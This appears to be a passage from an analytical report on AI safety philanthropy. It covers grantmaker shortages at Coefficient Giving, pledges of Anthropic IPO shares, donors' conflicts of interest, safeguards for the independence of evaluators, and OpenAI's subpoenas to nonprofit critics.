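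In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) made a rough, 20-minute estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell had just spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's governance team, where he regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. His account is direct evidence, from inside the largest funder, that policy groups can miss out on funding for reasons unrelated to their quality.

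Coefficient Giving made the shortage of time worse by increasingly looking for gaps in the field, recruiting founders to fill them and helping those founders start organisations. Muehlhauser wrote that this takes far more staff time per dollar than reading applications. Policy groups that the team didn't already know also lost an obvious way to apply when the call for governance proposals closed.

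The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found the shortage hard to understand. He named five groups, including METR, MATS and Tarbell, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The fund hires people temporarily to give away millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. Alexander argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

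### How a good group can stay short of money

Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group his organisation admires might still need money. Imagine a policy group that gets $3 million a year from Coefficient Giving and could use $5 million:

1. The group wants other donors to provide the extra $2 million, so that it depends less on one funder, but their money is harder to find.
2. The extra $2 million would do some good, but less per dollar than Coefficient Giving requires.
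3. Coefficient Giving renewed the grant in January. In June the group finds two people it would like to hire, but grantmakers can't reassess every group every few months.
4. The group has asked for a larger grant and nobody has had time to look at the request.

The group might also have won a large grant that outsiders hadn't heard about. Julia Wise noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not as generously as he wanted.

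Hazell mentions a reason that isn't on Muehlhauser's list. Donors sometimes have firm preferences against projects their grantmakers would like to fund. He hadn't found this a big problem himself, but knew others who had. It could matter more for political advocacy, which many donors are already cautious about, than for interpretability research.

### The case for simpler, faster grants

One commenter asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate each grant less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, funders in the field were already demanding less rigour than a year earlier. Muehlhauser was more cautious in his answer to Alexander, saying that he knew things about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's choices that made him doubt them, and that he wondered whether people with more time would have made the same decisions.

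The case for quick grants depends on what would otherwise happen to the money. Suppose $10 million for a well-known group would do half as much good as the same sum for an excellent new organisation that nobody has yet had time to create. The funder should wait if there is a better than even chance that the new organisation will be created before the money would come too late to help. Otherwise, it should fund the well-known group now. Muehlhauser's own warning that AI is advancing faster than society can prepare weakens the case for waiting. That warning is therefore a good argument for hiring grantmakers, but also for some of the quick grants Alexander wanted.

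A funder could make large grants to familiar groups more easily than hundreds of small ones. Another commenter pointed out that legal and administrative costs rise with the number of grants, whatever their size. But faster decisions for existing grantees wouldn't do much for a new policy group, which would gain more from a small first grant, such as those BlueDot already makes within days.

Critics also doubted that suitable grantmakers were so rare. Muehlhauser had extended the deadline because too few people had applied, but one applicant later posted a rejection email in which Coefficient Giving said it had received more than 1,500 applications for a group of jobs that included these. Muehlhauser explained that Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people than planned because too few applicants meet its standard, and that managers' time is scarce too. Several commenters replied that it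 should hire more managers or accept slightly weaker candidates. Muehlhauser named four colleagues who had done well after joining with little experience, and another commenter noted that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. A good candidate from a less famous university might reasonably wonder whether Coefficient Giving selects for ability or for a familiar background.

Marcus Abramovitch questioned the need for more grantmakers. He estimated that there were about 50 for 1,400 people working on AI safety, or one for every 28. If an average organisation has ten staff, each would be responsible for only about three organisations. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio left out people who could join the field if someone funded them. Finding those people takes most of the effort.

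That answer depends on whether grantmakers are good at starting new organisations. Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought field-building of this kind was usually very hard and hadn't seen evidence that it worked well enough to justify more staff. Hazell's best public example of a successful early grant is MATS, which got $250,000 in 2019 when it was a side project with five fellows. But MATS began as other people's idea, so it is better evidence for backing unproven applicants than for recruiting founders. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to publish, which may be true but means outsiders can't check them.

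### How far to trust stated reasons

Muehlhauser was advertising jobs and Hazell was encouraging people to become grantmakers, so both had a reason to emphasise the shortage. Their account has some support, though, because Coefficient Giving gave up a steady supply of governance proposals to free staff time. It would have had little reason to do that if its staff had time to spare.

Hazell's account of becoming a grantmaker is easier to believe because parts of it are unflattering. He wrote that he took the job because it was the only AI safety job open to him, he admired the people there and he was running out of savings. He decided only afterwards that the work was unusually valuable. He also thought Coefficient Giving had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

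People may also overlook their own motives, or prefer not to admit them. Career concerns got one of the lowest ratings in Bo and colleagues' survey, yet one technical researcher told them she avoided human studies partly because colleagues might dismiss such studies as women's work. A doctoral student planned to work on the topics they cared about while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research, so a supervisor who saw only the thesis would misread the student's motives.

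Muehlhauser's four reasons have a different weakness. Together they could explain almost any funding gap, and he declined to discuss particular groups, so a rejected policy group can't tell whether to improve its work, look for other donors or wait. One commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each group. The fund could then support the groups that were only waiting for attention, and be more careful with those whose work Coefficient Giving had judged too weak.

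Coefficient Giving could also test its explanation against its own records. If good policy groups are short of money because its staff are short of time, the groups in its queue should get larger grants once the new grantmakers have settled in, even if the groups haven't changed. If most of them are still short of money a year later, low expected returns or donors' preferences would be the more likely cause.

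## Donations from AI company wealth and the independence of recipients

Donors' preferences will matter more once Anthropic's founders and staff start giving away their shares. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at that valuation, according to KSL. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecast that the field's main funders would give a total of $1.85 billion in 2026. Even a small part of the new money could change which AI risk work gets done, and some people worry that it will mostly go to groups that AI companies are comfortable with.

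### Pledged, transferred and spent

Most of the money has been pledged but not yet given. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the pledges are voluntary and Anthropic's founders can withdraw them.

Anthropic's staff have also pledged shares to charity, and the company has promised to give three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer staff. About half of employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. In October 2026, Anthropic committed another 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set level.

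UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays a TechCrunch estimate that covers the fund, the staff pledges and the company's matching gifts. It leaves out the founders and uses a share price of about $95. Repricing everything at the $83 of the public sale and adding the founders gives these figures:

| Who promised | Shares promised | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
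| Seven co-founders | 80% of their holdings | $112bn |
| Public Benefit Fund | About 850 million | $71bn |
| Company match for staff gifts | About 550 million | $46bn |
| Staff | About 240 million, estimated | $20bn |
| Total | | $249bn |

The total is about 17% of the company, a little below Anthropic's own figure of roughly 20%. It changes daily with the share price. On 24 November the shares fell as low as $80.01, according to *Anthropic Aktie*. That drop of $3 a share reduced the total by about $9 billion, nearly five times what the field's funders expected to give in the whole year.

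Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. After the two early sales that Anthropic allows, most will need a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will then have to wait 60 days before the first sale under that plan, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the founders can't sell most of their stock for a year.

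Shares can also change hands without reaching a charity. UA.News reports that the Public Benefit Fund has received its 5%, but the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still controls the shares. Employees' gifts may stay in donor-advised funds for years. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

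The sums Anthropic has given directly are far smaller. They include $40 million for Public First Action and $50 million for the city of San Francisco. It has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work. Fortune (2026) reports that another programme, Claude Corps, promises $10,000 to each of at least 400 nonprofits that host its members, which comes to at least $4 million. Nobody has published a total for what founders and staff have already given.

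In OpenAI's case, a nonprofit already owns the money. Taylor (2025) said in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. By spring 2026 it held about 26% of the company, worth roughly $220 billion at a valuation of $850 billion. Its first grant programme was $50 million for AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity, none of which is AI risk work. The foundation has since made "AI resilience" one of its main areas. The bulletin's guess of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 would be about 0.1% of the stake.

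### The argument that the money will favour friendly work

Critics don't need to assume that anyone at Anthropic wants to silence them. Their argument has four steps:

1. The donors hold shares in an AI company.
2. Some policies, such as a ban on training more capable models, would lower the value of those shares.
3. The donors, or advisers they trust, choose who gets the money.
4. Groups that hope for the money know this and avoid work the donors might dislike.

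Transformer quotes a forum user who expected donors in the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". According to the article, MIRI and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, are unlikely to receive much from sales of Anthropic's stock. If this is right, funding for the field could grow a lot with little of it going to the field's most radical critics.

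### How much a donor stands to lose

The donors clearly hold shares, and the founders, who hold the most, must keep them longest. Staff also recognise this as a conflict of interest. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months there and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that leaving before any shares vested meant having nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

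Whether the shares would affect a particular gift depends on how many the donor has. Suppose a $1 million gift gives a campaign group an extra 0.1% chance of winning a law that would halve Anthropic's share price. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $5 million if the law passed, so the gift creates an expected loss of $5,000. Few people ready to give $1 million would change their minds over $5,000. A founder's holding is worth about $20 billion, so the same gift would create an expected loss of $10 million, ten times the gift.

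Financial self-interest is therefore a much better reason to expect bias from founders than from ordinary staff. Staff might still avoid the campaign group because they think it's wrong, or because giving to it would be awkward at work. Someone who thinks Anthropic makes the world safer will usually oppose shutting it down, whether or not they own shares.

Pledging shares to charity removes less of the conflict of interest than it seems to. An employee who has pledged all their shares won't get richer if the price rises, but the charities will. In the example, a law that halved the share price would reduce promised giving by about $125 billion, so a 0.1% chance of that is an expected loss of $125 million. Even a completely selfless donor who hopes the money will cure diseases has a strong reason to protect the share price, as does a charity that expects to receive some of it.

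If an employee sells Anthropic shares and puts the cash in a donor-advised fund, a fall in the company's share price no longer affects that money. Selling doesn't change the donor's beliefs or friendships, but it removes the financial stake, so this part of the problem should shrink as the limits on selling expire. It will last longer at the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly a stake in one company.

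### Which policies the donors would oppose

Many proposals for regulating AI wouldn't hurt Anthropic much, and an audit law might help it against its rivals. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is evidence that a company with a lot to lose will fund advocacy for some regulation. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on an effective altruist forum, argues that Anthropic has also lobbied against strong regulation. Both can be true if the company supports rules it can meet and opposes those that would seriously constrain it.

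Individual donors sometimes go further than the company does. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, still wants to fund work on limiting the speed of AI development. His example is strong evidence that some shareholders will pay for policies that could cost them money, though his fortune doesn't come mainly from Anthropic and he doesn't work there.

The argument is therefore much more persuasive about a halt to AI development than about regulation in general. PauseAI has good reason to expect hostility from these donors, but a think tank that designs audits or incident reporting has little reason to, and its work might appeal to them.

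### Rules that steer money away from campaigning

Anthropic's giving programmes favour research over campaigning even if no donor is biased. The staff match applies to gifts to charities, so a longer-serving employee who gives $1 million in shares to a research charity can bring it $4 million. The same gift to a 501(c)(4) that lobbies full-time stays at $1 million. To be the better choice, the lobbying group would have to do four times as much good per dollar, before counting any tax deduction, though tax rules matter far less to these donors than the match.

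Anthropic has also ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. This protects the public from a company using a charitable fund to influence elections, but it also means that the fund's $71 billion can't go to the kind of work the field funds least. Anthropic can still pay for political campaigning from its ordinary budget, as it did with Public First Action, but the fund can't support campaigning by other groups.

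Anthropic has not said publicly who will choose the fund's recipients. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the company plans to explain the fund's governance in the coming months and to publish a report on its public benefit. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said in Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that it was hard to discuss anything so abstract.

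### Advisers and the complaint from PauseAI US

Staff choose where their own gifts go, but many will ask for advice, and a few organisations provide most of it. Coefficient Giving invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. Longview Philanthropy, Astralis and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar services. If thousands of employees rely on the same few advisers, their decisions will be less independent of one another.

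It's less clear how much the donors have in common. Transformer expects effective altruism to have an outsize influence on their giving, and TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions also pointed to AI safety groups and charities linked to the movement. But while Anthropic has about 5,300 staff, Dagens PS reports that only a little over 60 current and former employees have publicly pledged 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, an effective altruist group. At least one founder planned to give to a savings programme for American children, according to the US Treasury secretary. Much of the money may go to causes unrelated to AI.

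Holly Elmore of PauseAI US says Coefficient Giving won't fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving does have ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving's predecessor, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving also hopes to advise Anthropic's new donors, which gives it a reason not to offend them even if it holds no shares.

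Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Moskovitz and Tuna have transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit that their spokesperson didn't name, so outsiders can't tell whether the nonprofit still holds the shares or who will spend the proceeds.

Coefficient Giving may have turned down PauseAI US for other reasons. By early 2025 its main donors had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on the possible sentience of AI systems, and groups such as MIRI. MIRI wants to stop the race to build more powerful AI, but most of the others were no threat to Anthropic. A general dislike of controversial causes would explain the whole list better than a wish to protect Anthropic. Grantmakers may also think calling for a pause is a bad strategy. Tax law doesn't explain the refusal,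 because PauseAI US is a charity.

To test Elmore's claim, someone could compare Coefficient Giving's decisions with those of funders that have no ties to Anthropic. If those funders also turn down PauseAI US after reading the same application, Anthropic's interests probably aren't the reason. If they fund it generously, her explanation becomes more plausible. Funders seldom publish their rejections, so for now her accusation rests on Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic.

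### Whether several rich donors would help

Groups that depend on one funder could gain a good deal from new donors, even if those donors all own AI shares. Berger doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to be overwhelmingly dominant as the money grows. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, a group that criticises one may find donors at the other.

This protection works only when the donors' interests differ. A law that halted the training of more capable models would hurt both Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation, so a campaign for it would need donors without a large stake in either company. Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations, is one possible source. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described its aim as curbing AI developers' influence, though much of its money is for other causes.

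There is little evidence that recipients are already changing their work. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs the Wild Animal Initiative, said his group had tried to be "gentle and slow and respectful" in approaching Anthropic's future donors. That is normal fundraising courtesy, and his charity studies wild animals, not AI. But a policy group hoping for the same donations might delay a harsh report about Anthropic, and nobody outside the group would find out. Researchers could look for this by comparing what groups publish about AI companies before and after they start asking company staff for money. In medicine and nutrition, sponsored studies tend to favor the sponsor, but that evidence comes from companies whose own products were being studied.

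### Evaluators that need access and gifts

The problem is more serious for groups that check whether a company's models are safe. They need the company's permission to study an unreleased model, and they may also want donations from its staff. Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy recommends that major AI companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, observed that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for possible reviewers. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from employees who own them.

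Such gifts could influence an evaluator more than a fee would, even though a fee looks worse. Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million a year. If Anthropic pays it $3 million under a contract signed before the tests begin, and must pay regardless of the results, a harsh report costs the evaluator nothing that year. If Anthropic's employees instead give it $3 million every December, after reading its reports, a harsh report could cost it 30% of its budget without anyone at the company making a threat.

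OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Redwood didn't need OpenAI's money to survive, because Coefficient Giving had given it $36 million the previous November. That should have made it easier for Redwood to report bad news. But Redwood could study the incident only with OpenAI's cooperation, so a sceptic at Anthropic might worry that it would go easy on OpenAI to keep its access. A sceptic at OpenAI might worry that Redwood would be too harsh, because its main funder has ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's biggest rival.

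### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing company payment | Direct dependence on the company's budget | Gifts from staff; need for access |
| Recusal | Decisions by people with a known tie | Loyalty among their colleagues |
| Blind trust | The donor's knowledge of current holdings | The stake, until the trustee sells |
| Pooled fund | A single donor's choice of recipients | Interests that most of the donors share |
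| Disclosure | Secrecy | The conflict itself |

Refusing company money is the easiest of these safeguards to check. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it uses free access and computing credits from them, and the Tarbell Center refuses money from frontier companies. Neither rule settles whether to accept gifts from the companies' employees. An evaluator could also refuse donations from anyone who works at or owns a large stake in a company it tests. That would be expensive, because those people may soon be the field's largest group of donors.

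Recusal means that someone with a conflict of interest takes no part in a decision. It works well at a large funder, where a colleague can take over, but badly at a small evaluator whose staff all have friends at Anthropic. Karnofsky noted that many Anthropic employees know the AI safety community well.

Blind trusts suit politicians with many investments, because the trustee can sell some and buy others without telling them. They would do little for Anthropic's founders yet, because a founder who can't sell most of their shares for a year knows the trust still holds them. A simpler rule is to give decisions to people who have no stake. Anthropic follows this rule for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board and hold no Anthropic shares. The company could apply the same rule to whoever chooses the Public Benefit Fund's recipients.

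Pooled funds separate donors from recipients. Humanity AI's members planned to put their money into a fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors would manage, so a group that annoyed one foundation could still receive money from the pool. A pool funded by Anthropic employees would be less useful, since most of the donors would have the same interest. Such a pool would help most if its managers committed money for several years and couldn't take it back because of what a recipient published.

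Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers judge the other risks for themselves. Reporting the share of a recipient's budget that comes from people with stakes in AI companies would be more useful than listing donors' names. A list doesn't show that share, because a gift from a donor-advised fund may appear under the name of the charity that runs the fund.

An evaluator is probably best served by several years of funding from donors with no stake in the companies it tests, along with a written right to publish its findings. With that funding, it can afford to publish a harsh report, but the company can still refuse access next time. A law requiring companies to admit qualified evaluators would prevent this, but donors can't enact one.

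### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A group that refuses all company money can still come under pressure from a company's lawyers. In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to nonprofit critics while Elon Musk was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional business.

One of the nonprofits was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, a California law on AI safety. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinnertime to deliver a subpoena. According to Calvin, OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He said Musk didn't fund Encode, and he believed the company was using the Musk case to intimidate people who supported the bill.

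Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to involve itself in the case by filing a brief in support of Musk. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or other competitors were behind its critics, and Kwon described subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit. But Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that the situation didn't "seem great".

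OpenAI had a fair reason to ask Encode about Musk, since a court would want to know whether one side had paid for a supposedly independent brief. That reason doesn't justify asking for messages about a state bill, and it is weaker for questioning nonprofits that had filed nothing in the case. Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a subpoena takes lawyers and staff time, which is a much heavier burden for a nonprofit with a handful of employees than for a company. Donors who want independent critics may need to pay for legal defence as well as research.
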